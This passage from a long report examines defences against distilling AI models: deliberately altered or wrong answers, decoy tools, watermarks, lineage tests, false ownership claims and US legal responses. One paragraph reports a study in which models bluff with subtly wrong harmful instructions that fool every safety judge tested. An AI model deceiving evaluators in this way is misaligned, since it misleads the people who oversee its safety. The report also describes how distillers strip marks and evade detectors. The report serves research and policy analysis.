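| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling looks worthwhile against the passive student, whose accuracy falls by 23 points while the provider's falls by 5. But the adaptive student loses only 5 points, so honest customers lose about as much accuracy as the distiller does, and the answers take nearly three times as long to generate. Product of experts does a little better, and a judge model also rated its reasoning as easier to check. The adaptive student is still a weak adversary, though, and a distiller who also chose prompts carefully or sent more queries could presumably recover more of the lost accuracy.

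Real distillers usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small students on answers from a teacher that used antidistillation sampling, then applied reinforcement learning. At its three strengths, the defence lowered the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the students performed almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers. They also did better than a student that had skipped distillation, so even the altered answers were a useful starting point.

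Only the highest strength did lasting damage, and at that strength the teacher performed too poorly to be worth using. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would deter a provider. Their largest student in this test had only half a billion parameters, so the exact results may not hold for a commercial model. But the result is consistent with the role of cold-start data, which only has to get the student to succeed occasionally.

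DOGe and trace rewriting have had far less scrutiny than antidistillation sampling, so their better published results may partly reflect easier tests. Allouah and colleagues found signs of the same gap between passive and adaptive students in another type of defence, and found that rewriting can make the reasoning considerably less readable.

### Answers that are wrong on purpose

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared simpler defences, including giving wrong answers to a random share of prompts. The teacher, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, answered 10,000 prompts. Jiang applied each defence to the same answers before training a 7-billion-parameter student on them. Jiang also tested the teacher's altered answers to measure how much each defence would harm honest customers.

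| Defence | Student's maths score | Share of the teacher's own maths score lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | None |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 8% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 24% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 13% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 84% |

Wrong answers hurt customers far more than they hurt the student. Customers need the particular answer they asked for to be right, and they often ask because they can't check it themselves. The student learns from thousands of examples and can tolerate a fair number of bad ones. Its score for open-ended conversation did fall, but only from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. A more careful distiller would do better, because a program can check most maths and coding answers and discard the wrong ones.

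Paraphrasing has the opposite problem, because it keeps the content that the student model learns from. It also introduced errors into code, so it harmed customers without benefiting the provider.

The results for removing the reasoning, which looks like the one strong defence, are hard to interpret. The teacher's own maths score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, even though it had already solved the problems before the defence deleted anything. If the deletion often removed the final answer as well, the student's poor score would partly come from training on incomplete answers. The student's coding score didn't fall, perhaps because a working program shows how to solve the problem without a separate explanation.

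All of Jiang's results come from one pair of models in the same family. The student was already capable, so it may have kept much of its score because of its earlier training. Wrong answers might lower a weaker student's score more.

### Decoys

A provider can plant false content for the distiller to pick up instead of making real answers worse. Libon and colleagues describe an example that came to light in March 2026, when the source code of Claude Code, a programming assistant, leaked. Claude Code sends the model a list of tools it may use, such as a file editor or a search function. According to the blog post that Libon and colleagues cite, one feature in the leaked code made Anthropic's API silently add invented tools to that list. Another replaced the model's reasoning between tool calls with summaries.

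The invented tools were presumably meant to contaminate records of Claude at work. A student model trained on those records to use tools might try to use ones that don't exist. Libon and colleagues don't report how well this works. Unlike antidistillation sampling, the invented tools don't make Claude less useful to a programmer who just wants a bug fixed, as long as Claude ignores them. But the method depends on secrecy. Once distillers know which tools are false, they can remove them from the data, and the leak gave them a good reason to look. Anthropic could respond by inventing new ones, which is much easier than retraining a model.

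Models can also produce unplanned decoys. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) that some models respond to harmful requests with instructions that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong. This can protect the public, since a would-be attacker may waste weeks on a recipe that doesn't work. It also misleads people probing the safeguards into thinking they have bypassed them.

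But it misleads safety evaluators in the same way. They often use another model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and bluffing fooled every such judge that Panfilov and colleagues tried. An evaluator who counts a useless recipe as a successful attack will underestimate the model's safety. A comparison of two companies' safeguards could rank them in the wrong order if one company's model tends to bluff and the other's tends to refuse.

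Panfilov and colleagues could reliably detect the bluffing from the model's internal activity. Outside evaluators who can only send queries lack the developer's access to that activity, so the bluffing hinders independent testing most. The behaviour also varied unpredictably, even between models of the same family, so developers can't rely on it as a safeguard. It would be risky even if it were consistent, because an expert may spot and correct the error, and a wrong recipe for an explosive can still kill the person who follows it or their neighbours.

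### How subtle an alteration can be

The American agencies advise subtle alterations, but in the same document they say that Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures. An alteration large enough to harm a student model may also be large enough to notice.

A distiller can detect a drop in accuracy with relatively few questions. Suppose a model normally gets 10% of one type of question wrong, and the provider's alteration raises this to 15%. If the distiller sends 400 questions with known answers, they should see about 40 errors normally and about 60 after the alteration. The normal count varies by only about six between sets of questions, so 60 errors would be a clear warning. If the alteration added just one percentage point of errors, the distiller would need about 10,000 questions to be equally sure. That is a small number for a campaign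 that collects millions of answers, and one extra percentage point of errors would hardly harm the student.

This check fails if only the reasoning changes and the final answers stay correct. The distiller then has to judge the reasoning text itself. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is easy with antidistillation sampling. In its tests, about 59% of the text in the altered reasoning traces had no meaningful content, and the average trace contained about 600 repeated tokens.

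Hartman and colleagues designed a defence that should be harder to spot. After the teacher has finished, the defence deletes whole sentences in which the teacher plans, expresses uncertainty or checks its own work. Earlier research had found that a few sentences, often of these kinds, strongly influence the rest of a model's reasoning. A student trained on what remains learns the calculations but not how to organise them. The final answers don't change, so neither does the teacher's measured accuracy. The defence also withstood two simple countermeasures.

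Even so, the deletions become easier to notice as more sentences are removed. A judge model rated the coherence, fluency and completeness of solutions to competition maths problems at 4.62 before any deletions, 4.34 with up to five sentences missing and 2.56 with up to thirty missing. Ratings for school maths solutions, which are shorter, fell faster, from 4.89 to 1.73 with up to fifteen sentences missing. Hartman and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that, under simplified assumptions about how a model writes, the limit on detectability rises in proportion to the number of deletions. The deletions also remove sentences that show where the model was unsure, which a person checking the solution would want to read.

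A distiller who notices an alteration must still work out which accounts and answers it affects, and may throw away good data along with the bad. The agencies suggest only that alterations can reduce what a campaign gains, which is a realistic aim. Zhipu's switch from Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards were spoiling Zhipu's data, to another American company's model suggests the likely result. The switch protected Fable but did little for the other company.

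### Customers who get worse answers

Few providers would want to alter everyone's answers, because that would make their product worse for every customer. Javaheri and colleagues point out that users would choose a better model over a better-defended one. The agencies recommend that a provider alter only the answers it gives to suspected distillers, so it has to be right about whom it suspects. If it altered the answers for every account flagged in the earlier base-rate example, it would give worse answers to about eleven honest customers for every distiller.

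These customers would be worse off in one respect than if the provider had banned them, because they would know about a ban and could appeal or go to a competitor. With altered answers, they may spend days looking for a mistake in their own work, or never notice the errors and pass them on to others. Their work is also likely to depend on the answers, because heavy, repetitive use is what attracts suspicion. Researchers who run benchmarks are among them, and they could publish results for a version of the model that nobody else uses.

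The provider can reduce the harm by altering answers only in campaigns that a person has investigated and confirmed. But by then it is usually sure enough to ban the accounts. Altering the answers instead gives the provider time to study the campaign while the distiller collects poor data. That may be worthwhile against an operator who would replace banned accounts within hours, but much less so against a small operator whom a ban would stop.

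A developer could also alter only the reasoning and leave final answers correct. This protects a customer who needs only the answer, but not a student trying to learn the method or an engineer who has to check each step before signing off a design.

### Whether the provider is deceiving people

The other objection is that a company deceives whoever receives its answers if it sells them as the best its model can produce and secretly makes some of them worse. This would be true even if the company never suspected the wrong person. Customers who learn of the practice also have reason to suspect that any later mistake was deliberate, since they can't tell deliberate errors from ordinary ones.

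The usual reply is that distillers have little right to complain, since many of them gave false names, paid through resellers to hide who they were, and agreed to terms they meant to break. Security companies also routinely deceive intruders, as GreyNoise does with its honeypots. This is a reasonable defence of lying to distillers, but the comparison with honeypots is weaker than it looks. A honeypot deceives almost no honest people because they have no reason to connect to a fake server, but an AI company would be setting its trap inside a product that millions of honest people use.

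A provider could state in its terms that it may alter answers when it suspects distillation. It would then no longer be hiding the practice, and the warning might deter some distillers. But customers still wouldn't know from a general notice whether their own answers had been changed, which they would need to know to protect themselves.

Some alterations are more likely to harm customers than others. A refusal or a summary gives the customer less, but they can usually see that something is missing. Invented tools are false but rarely affect the work the customer asked for. A false answer is the hardest to justify, because the customer may act on it, and a wrong dose or faulty code can injure people who have never used the model. The experiments give little reason to take that risk, since wrong answers to 30% of prompts lowered the maths score of Jiang's student model by about one point. A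 provider that does alter answers should at least keep a record of them, so that it can tell a wrongly suspected customer which ones not to trust.

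## Marks and tests that trace a copied model, and how the defences compare

If a distiller's student model later goes on sale, the provider can query it for signs of where it learned its skills. The provider can prepare for this by hiding a statistical signal, called a provenance mark, in its answers so that any model trained on them will carry it too. Lineage tests, which use a set of questions to judge whether one model derives from another, need no such preparation. Neither method prevents copying, but both could support an accusation with evidence that outsiders can check, unlike a provider's private logs.

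### How a mark works

In the best-known kind of mark, the provider divides the vocabulary into a new green list and red list before the model generates each token. The provider uses a secret key and the last few tokens to choose the green list, then raises the scores of the tokens on it so that the model picks them more often. Readers without the key can't tell which tokens are green.

The tilt is larger when several next tokens are plausible. In the main experiments of *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024), a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, and the mark multiplies the odds of picking a green token by about 20. If the green tokens would together have 25% of the probability without the mark, they have 87% with it. But if a single red token, such as a digit in a sum, has 99.9% of the probability, the green tokens together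 rise only from 0.1% to 2%. The mark therefore affects the wording of an explanation much more than its arithmetic.

A student trained on marked answers learns to make the teacher's tokens more likely, including the extra green ones. To test a suspect, the provider has it continue many passages and counts the green tokens. For a model that never trained on marked text, the green lists are effectively random, so its share of green tokens should be close to γ, the green fraction of the vocabulary. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, show that the probability of an innocent model reaching a green share of g or more over n tokens is at most

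p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

The table applies this formula with half of the vocabulary green.

| Tokens tested | Green tokens | Share | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 530 | 53% | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 5,300 | 53% | 0.000000015 |
| 10,000 | 5,050 | 50.5% | 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 505,000 | 50.5% | 2 × 10⁻²² |

A tilt of three percentage points is weak evidence over 1,000 tokens but strong evidence over 10,000. A tilt of half a point takes far more text to detect, so a provider may have to query the suspected copy thousands of times.

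### Radioactive text

Sander and colleagues call marked text "radioactive" because it contaminates models trained on it. They had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, and trained an older Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. The amount of marked data they needed for strong evidence (p below 0.00001) depended on what the provider could see.

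| What the provider has | Marked share of the training data that was enough |
|---|---|
| The suspect's parameters and a record of the answers its developer received | 1% |
| Only the suspect's text, and that record | 1% |
| The suspect's parameters but no record | 5% |
| Only the suspect's text and no record | About 10% |

The last row applies to a provider facing a closed rival that used proxy services. Such a provider has good reason to keep the answers it sends to suspicious accounts, because it may then need only a tenth as much marked data.

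The test can wrongly flag an innocent model if it counts phrases repeated from the prompt. The provider prompts the suspect with marked text to bring out the mark, and a model that repeats phrases from that text will produce green tokens without having trained on marked text. When Sander and colleagues counted these repeats, innocent models that they could only query got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. After they excluded the repeats, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected of an innocent model.

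A mark is also harder for a student to learn when more of the preceding tokens determine the green list, because there are more combinations to learn and the student sees each one less often. In a test of 30,000 tokens from students trained entirely on marked text, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ when one preceding token determined the list, 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and 0.04 with four.

Further training weakens a mark. When Sander and colleagues trained a student again on human-written conversations, the p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. But *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that students could lose a mark through further training on ordinary text. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found that a distiller can deliberately remove an inherited mark and keep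 what the student learned.

### Antidistillation fingerprinting

Xu and colleagues designed a mark that students should learn more easily. They adapt antidistillation sampling so that it favours tokens that will teach the student to prefer green ones, instead of tokens that will harm it. The change to each token's score is proportional to

q(token) × (1 − L) if the token is green, or −q(token) × L if it is red

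where q is the proxy student's probability for the token and L is the total probability it gives to green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives "so" 60%, "then" 30% and "fibre" 10%, and that "so" and "fibre" are green. L is then 0.7, and the three changes are +0.18, −0.21 and +0.03. An ordinary mark would boost "so" and "fibre" equally, but this one gives the implausible word very little help, so the text stays more readable.

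In the main comparison, a 7-billion-parameter teacher answered 7,473 school maths problems. Xu and colleagues trained 100 students on marked answers and 100 on unmarked ones. When they could only query the students, and the proxy came from a different model family, the new mark identified 55% of the marked students without a false alarm, compared with 24% for the ordinary mark. With only 100 unmarked students tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%, which is high for an accusation of theft.

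A stronger mark also makes the teacher less accurate. The teacher solved 67% of the problems at the strength used in this comparison, against about 80% at a weaker setting. To spare other customers, Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the answers sent to suspected distillers, but the signal weakened when they mixed marked answers with unmarked ones.

Even a clear result shows only that marked text reached the student's training data. People post chatbots' answers online, and Sander and colleagues note that workers hired to write training examples sometimes use a chatbot to write them, so a developer's model can pick up a mark even if the developer never queried the provider's model. To assess the US Treasury Secretary's statement that many Chinese models contain American watermarks, outsiders would need to know how strong the signals were and what scores similar models got without training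 on marked text. Those scores would help show how often the test gives false positives. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) found that a mark passed to a student trained on 40,000 generated texts, but its test also flagged students trained on unmarked text slightly more often than the intended 1%.

### What a model calls itself, and how it answers

When a model carries no mark, people often start by asking it who made it. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of 27 models showed confusion about their identity. The paper also collected earlier cases, such as Google's Gemini-Pro telling Chinese users that it was Baidu's Wenxin. When the Chinese company iFlytek's Spark model directed a user to an OpenAI page, iFlytek blamed training data that Spark and OpenAI's model had in common. *Just Ask* (2026) found the same confusion in 11 of 41 models, five of which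 named OpenAI as their maker.

Li and colleagues attribute the confusion to hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, because the confused models answered other questions quite differently from the models they named. This difference is good evidence that they aren't renamed copies, but it doesn't rule out distillation, since a student model can keep its abilities while sounding nothing like its teacher.

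A developer can also remove evidence of copying. Microsoft's Phi-4 relied heavily on GPT's outputs in training, but it didn't get the highest score on the identity test in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), which suggests that its developers had cleaned up the references to identity in its training data.

Similar answers are also weak evidence of copying. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) compared students' answers with their teachers' before and after distillation. The similarity rose from 0.79 to 0.86 in one model family and from 0.81 to 0.87 in another, so most of it was there before distillation. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that two independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.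 AI-written text is now so common on the web that most new models have probably trained on some of the same text.

Kuditipudi and colleagues offer a rigorous test for a narrower question, whether somebody has further trained a published model. Developers shuffle their training data, and models predict the examples from late in training slightly better than the early ones. If a suspect model also predicts the late examples better, it almost certainly descends from that training run, because an independent model has no connection to the random order. The test gave p-values of 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of more than 40 derived models. It doesn't detect ordinary distillation, because a distilled student doesn't inherit the teacher's parameters.

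### Comparing a student with its earlier version

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at OpenAI, found a more promising approach in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. They measure how much better a model predicts a possible teacher's answers than an earlier version of the same model did:

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the current version

Suppose the loss on one teacher's answers fell from 1.2 to 0.9 per token, and on another's from 1.3 to 1.2. The scores are the drops, 0.3 and 0.1, which points to the first teacher. The difference, 0.2, must exceed a threshold before the method reports distillation, because some candidate will have the highest score even if the developer copied nobody. Using only the current version's loss works poorly, since some teachers' answers are easy for any model to predict.

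The method identified the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues trained. In a further experiment, 32 training examples were enough to reveal the teacher. The method also picked out DeepSeek's R1 from ten candidates for seven public models known to have trained on R1's answers. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers in the comparison, without its reasoning traces, the method identified none of the seven.

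That makes it less useful in the current disputes, because outsiders can't see the full reasoning of Claude or GPT. Anthropic and OpenAI could use their own hidden traces, but a distiller who trained on summaries or reconstructions never saw those, so the match might be poor. The method also needs token probabilities from the suspect model and a suitable earlier version of that model.

Deciding whether distillation had happened at all was harder than picking the teacher from a list of candidates. When Rawat and colleagues set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, it gave the right answer in 63 of 76 cases. With a teacher not used to set the threshold, that fell to 46 of 76. When the true teacher was missing from the list, which an investigator can't rule out, the full procedure attributed five of the 19 students to the wrong teacher.

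Models' training histories also increasingly overlap. Rawat and colleagues found signs that Alibaba had trained QwQ-32B on R1's answers. The release dates fit, but they call the finding preliminary because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another. *TokenPrint* (2026) could not reliably distinguish DeepSeek's students from other Chinese models in a comparison of 13 models. *Stemma* (2026) tries to avoid differences in wording by having models choose from a fixed set of answers, and reports more consistent results than earlier tests.

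### False ownership claims

Most of these tests assume an honest accuser. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined dishonest accusers in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, using image classifiers. In a typical scheme, the owner registers a set of test images and the unusual labels its model gives them. If a suspect model later gives enough of the same labels, a judge concludes that it is a copy.

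A dishonest accuser can make an unrelated model look copied by registering images altered so that most models will misread them in the same way. Researchers did this with 100 images for each of six schemes. Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service unrelated to their model, matched about 68% of the labels in five schemes and also failed the sixth scheme's test, which was different. It exceeded every threshold the researchers thought a judge might use. Making the images took about ten minutes once the accuser had trained a few models. A timestamp would not have exposed the fraud, because the accuser had registered the evidence in advance.

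*FIT-Print* (2025) also found existing methods vulnerable and proposed one that is harder to abuse. It would be simpler for the judge to write the test, or to try the accuser's test on several independent models and reject it if it flags them as copies too. These experiments used images, but language models may be vulnerable too, since an accuser who chooses the questions for a lineage test could look for ones that most capable models answer alike.

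A provider can also abuse marks by testing many keys and reporting only the best result. If it tries 1,000 keys on a model that was not trained on its answers, it can expect a lowest p-value of about 0.001 by chance. Registering a single key before the answers go out would prevent this.

### Ten defences against the same distillers

Developers of defences usually choose their own tests, so their results are hard to compare. In a benchmark published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues (not the group that studied false claims) tested six extraction methods and ten defences, with 1,000 queries in the main comparison. They first compared the extraction methods without any defence, using a large Llama model as teacher and a smaller one as student.

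| Extraction method | How the student learns | Test score | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Imitates complete answers | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Imitates answers stripped down to the solution | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| SODA | Learns to prefer the teacher's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| QEDKS | Imitates answers to generated questions and follow-ups | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | Repeatedly compares its own attempts with the teacher's answers | 57.41% | 0.289 |
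| GAD | Tries to fool a model that tells the two apart | 55.80% | 0.148 |

The more elaborate methods did no better than plain imitation. GAD's student also repeated itself far more than the others. SeqKD's student scored almost the same after 100 queries (60.70%) as after 10,000 (60.54%).

To test the defences, Liu and colleagues switched to two of Alibaba's Qwen models, a teacher with 72 billion parameters and a student with 7 billion, and used three of the extraction methods. The last defence, DuFFin, tests lineage by measuring how often a student and the teacher give the same answers to 508 multiple-choice questions.

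| Defence | Measure | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution test | Query batches flagged | 0% | 100% | Same queries as SeqKD |
| PRADA | Query batches flagged | 5% | 0% | Same queries as SeqKD |
| SEAT | Query batches flagged | 5% | 100% | Same queries as SeqKD |
| Antidistillation sampling | Change in student's score, in points | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| DOGe | Change in student's score, in points | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
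| Trace rewriting | Change in student's score, in points | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Antidistillation fingerprinting | p without and with the mark | 1 and 1 | 0.92 and 0.88 | 1 and 1 |
| Radioactivity | p without and with the mark | 0.36 and 0.32 | 0.000000026 and 0.000000025 | 0.03 and 0.18 |
| GINSEW, a third type of mark | Signal strength | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| DuFFin | Agreement with the teacher | 0.252 | 0.467 | 0.254 |

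Two detectors caught every batch from QEDKS, which expands three starting questions into nearly 1,000 similar ones. They caught almost nothing from SeqKD, which draws natural-looking questions from existing collections. However, each batch contained only 50 queries, and the distribution test had done best with 1,500. The false-alarm rates are even less certain, because they rest on only four batches of legitimate queries. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all legitimate batches would still flag none of these four one time in 16.

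Altering the answers clearly hurt only one student, the one that combined QEDKS with antidistillation sampling. Most of the other changes were smaller than a percentage point, too small to distinguish confidently from chance.

None of the marks gave usable evidence. The radioactivity test wrongly flagged QEDKS's student, which had trained on unmarked answers, with a p-value of about one in 38 million. Repeated phrases may have caused this false positive, as they had caused similar ones for Sander and colleagues.

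DuFFin did no better. Liu and colleagues compared its score for each of the three students with its score for each of four controls, models that had not learned from the teacher's answers. DuFFin scored the student higher in only two of the twelve pairs, a result of 0.167, whereas a perfect test would get 1 and guessing would average 0.5. The highest score, 0.705, went to a small Qwen model that Alibaba had trained itself, so the test may have detected a family resemblance to the teacher. With so few models, random scores would do this badly about 11% of the time, so the result doesn't show that DuFFin is worse than guessing, but it gives no reason to trust it.

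The training settings may explain much of the table. SeqKD's student trained on its 1,000 answers once, in about 31 small updates. QEDKS's student went through its answers twice, with roughly four times as many updates and a learning rate ten times as high. The SeqKD student's agreement with the teacher was close to the untrained model's 0.278, and a student that has hardly changed won't show much effect from a mark or an altered answer. Sander and colleagues used 3,000 updates and 100 times as many examples. They also used two preceding tokens to set the green list, while the benchmark used four, a setting at which Sander and colleagues' evidence had nearly vanished. The benchmark shows that marks fail under these conditions, but they could still work under better ones.

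Liu and colleagues also tested a distiller who rewrites the marked answers before training on them. This test used SeqKD and the Llama models. The table shows the results for the radioactivity mark.

| Answers used for training | Test score | Fidelity | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 58.29% | 0.374 | 0.90 |
| Marked | 58.05% | 0.377 | 0.31 |
| Marked, then paraphrased | 56.05% | 0.173 | 0.53 |
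| Marked, then translated and translated back | 48.62% | 0.088 | 0.80 |

Rewriting weakened the mark, but the mark was already too weak to prove anything. The damage to the student is clearer, especially after translation. Pan and colleagues removed marks without such a loss, which suggests that a more careful distiller could avoid much of this damage.

### Testing at the scale of a real campaign

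The benchmark's main comparison used 1,000 answers of up to 1,536 tokens each, or at most about 1.5 million tokens in total. DeepSeek's alleged campaign, at 150,000 exchanges, was 150 times as large, and MiniMax's alleged campaign was 13,000 times as large. The benchmark's teachers also date from 2024 and don't produce the long reasoning traces that recent campaigns targeted.

Larger campaigns would affect some defences differently from others. A student model trained on more marked text should learn the mark better, and a detector with more queries to examine can find weaker patterns. But a company copying a model also mixes in data from other sources, which dilutes the mark, and can spread its queries over thousands of accounts. It then usually applies reinforcement learning, which largely undid the effect of altered answers in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments. Sander and colleagues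 and Xu and colleagues trained their students only by imitation, so their results don't show whether a mark would survive reinforcement learning.

A realistic test would therefore need a current teacher model that reasons at length and uses tools, and at least several hundred thousand queries hidden among real customers' traffic. The student should learn from several sources and then go through reinforcement learning. Testers would also need to train the same student without the teacher's answers, to measure how much the campaign improved it and how much each defence reduced that gain. Libon and colleagues want every evaluation to state the distiller's query budget, data budget and interface profile, because companies and regulators may otherwise rely on a defence that has only passed an easy test.

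The most expensive part may be showing that the tests rarely flag models that aren't copies. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1%, testers would need to test about 300 such models with no false alarms. Some of those models should have been trained on web text that contains the teacher's answers, since an accused company is most likely to say that its model learned from such text. Outside researchers could assemble many of these models from public ones, but only the provider has the hidden reasoning and customer traffic that the rest of the test requires.

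## Legal and diplomatic measures, and their effect on legitimate testers

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is not itself illegal. A developer that could prove a rival had done this would still have to show that the rival got the answers unlawfully or broke the terms it agreed to when it opened an account.

### What a developer could sue over

The simplest claim is breach of contract, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using their models' answers to develop competing models. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a laboratory that bought the answers through a proxy service may never have done so. The proxy probably opened its account under a false name.

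A developer that won a case against a Chinese laboratory in a California court might not be able to collect damages. The court can seize assets in the United States, but the laboratory may have none there. China and the United States have no treaty requiring their courts to enforce each other's judgments, so the developer would have to persuade a Chinese court to enforce this one. The developer would also have to prove its losses. Someone usually paid for the queries, so the main loss is the advantage the rival gained, which outsiders can't measure.

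Copyright is even less promising. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), so an answer that Claude writes by itself probably has no copyright. Other countries may protect some AI output. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image, but gave it to the person who wrote the prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign their customers any rights they have in the answers. Even where copyright applies, it protects the wording of an answer and not the methods in it, which are mostly what make a student model useful.

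A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. American law allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it, but forbids obtaining secrets by misrepresentation. In Compulife v. Newman (2020), an appeals court held that using a program to copy a large part of a database of insurance quotes could be misappropriation, even though anybody could look up a single quote. AI developers sell answers to almost anyone, but they could make a similar argument about the copying of millions of answers. They would have a stronger case for reasoning traces, which they deliberately hide. According to Just Security, whether extracted outputs can be trade secrets at all is a novel question.

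The main American law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids access without authorisation. The Supreme Court ruled in Van Buren v. United States (2021) that somebody who is allowed to look up information doesn't break this law by doing so for a forbidden purpose. A distiller with a genuine account may therefore have broken only a contract. A distiller that used false credentials to get around a ban faces more legal risk, and according to Just Security, the act may fit such campaigns better than trade-secret law does. Prosecutors would still struggle to bring anyone in China to trial.

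Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged Congress in May 2025 to make intentional distillation a crime when it violates terms of service. That would close the legal gap, but it would also let companies decide through their terms which distillation counts as a crime.

### The reply that developers did the same

Critics reply that American developers trained their models on other people's work without permission. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's February 2026 report by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that media organisations and artists are still suing American developers over this.

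Just Security answers that the Chinese campaigns used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that authors can sue American developers in American courts. Both are real differences. Just Security also argues that the government has a security interest in keeping these abilities from the Chinese military, whatever the developers did. That may justify government action, but it doesn't answer the complaint about fairness.

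The criticism also matters legally. American developers defend their training on copyrighted books as fair use, an exception in copyright law. A company that says its model only learned from a novel will have trouble arguing that a rival stole from it by training on its model's answers. It could argue that the rival's model competes with its own, since harm to the market counts against fair use, but authors say the same about chatbots. Developers have a stronger case when they complain about false identities and evaded bans.

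### The White House memorandum

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed NSTM-4, the memorandum of 23 April 2026. He alleged that the distillers were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and were getting past models' safeguards to expose proprietary information.

Kratsios also wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Asia Times). He added that they can score comparably on select benchmarks at a lower cost, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. His account is more cautious than the agencies' September advisory, which called distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' model development.

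Kratsios promised that the administration would tell AI companies about the campaigns and who was behind them, help the companies coordinate, work with them to develop best practices for defence, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web noted that the memorandum was not binding and announced no sanctions. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) compared these promises to the ineffective steps the United States had taken during twenty years of Chinese intellectual-property theft. He was most disappointed that Kratsios had left out controls on chip exports, and suggested that an approaching meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi might explain the omission.

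The State Department sent Beijing a formal message and told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The September advisory, which describes the companies' methods and recommends defences, partly fulfils the first and third promises.

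Competition law makes the promise to help companies coordinate harder to keep. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites a Bloomberg report that leading developers shared little information about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust rules allowed. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission assured companies that they could share cyber threat information. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, has asked for a similar statement about distillation.

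### Bills in Congress

The most detailed proposal is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. Officials would have 180 days to identify the foreign organisations that had extracted American models and those that had sold them access. The State Department would publish the extractors' names. For attacks after that first assessment, a committee of officials would vote on adding the organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that can't receive certain American technology without a licence. The president could also block their property in the United States.

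The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. In June, Huizenga filed a version of it as an amendment with the House Rules Committee. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

Three later bills are at an earlier stage. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, describes one that would help companies work together against espionage and distillation. The *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act, is a Senate bill to deter model extraction. The AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define a distillation attack and then write voluntary guidance.

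| Bill | Chamber | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | House | Committee approval in April, amendment filed in June |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Senate | Introduced 23 July |
| BLADE Act | Senate | Introduced 5 August and sent to the Banking Committee |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | House | Sponsors announced it in October |

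Congress does not appear to have passed any of the four by early December 2026.

### Sanctions and export controls

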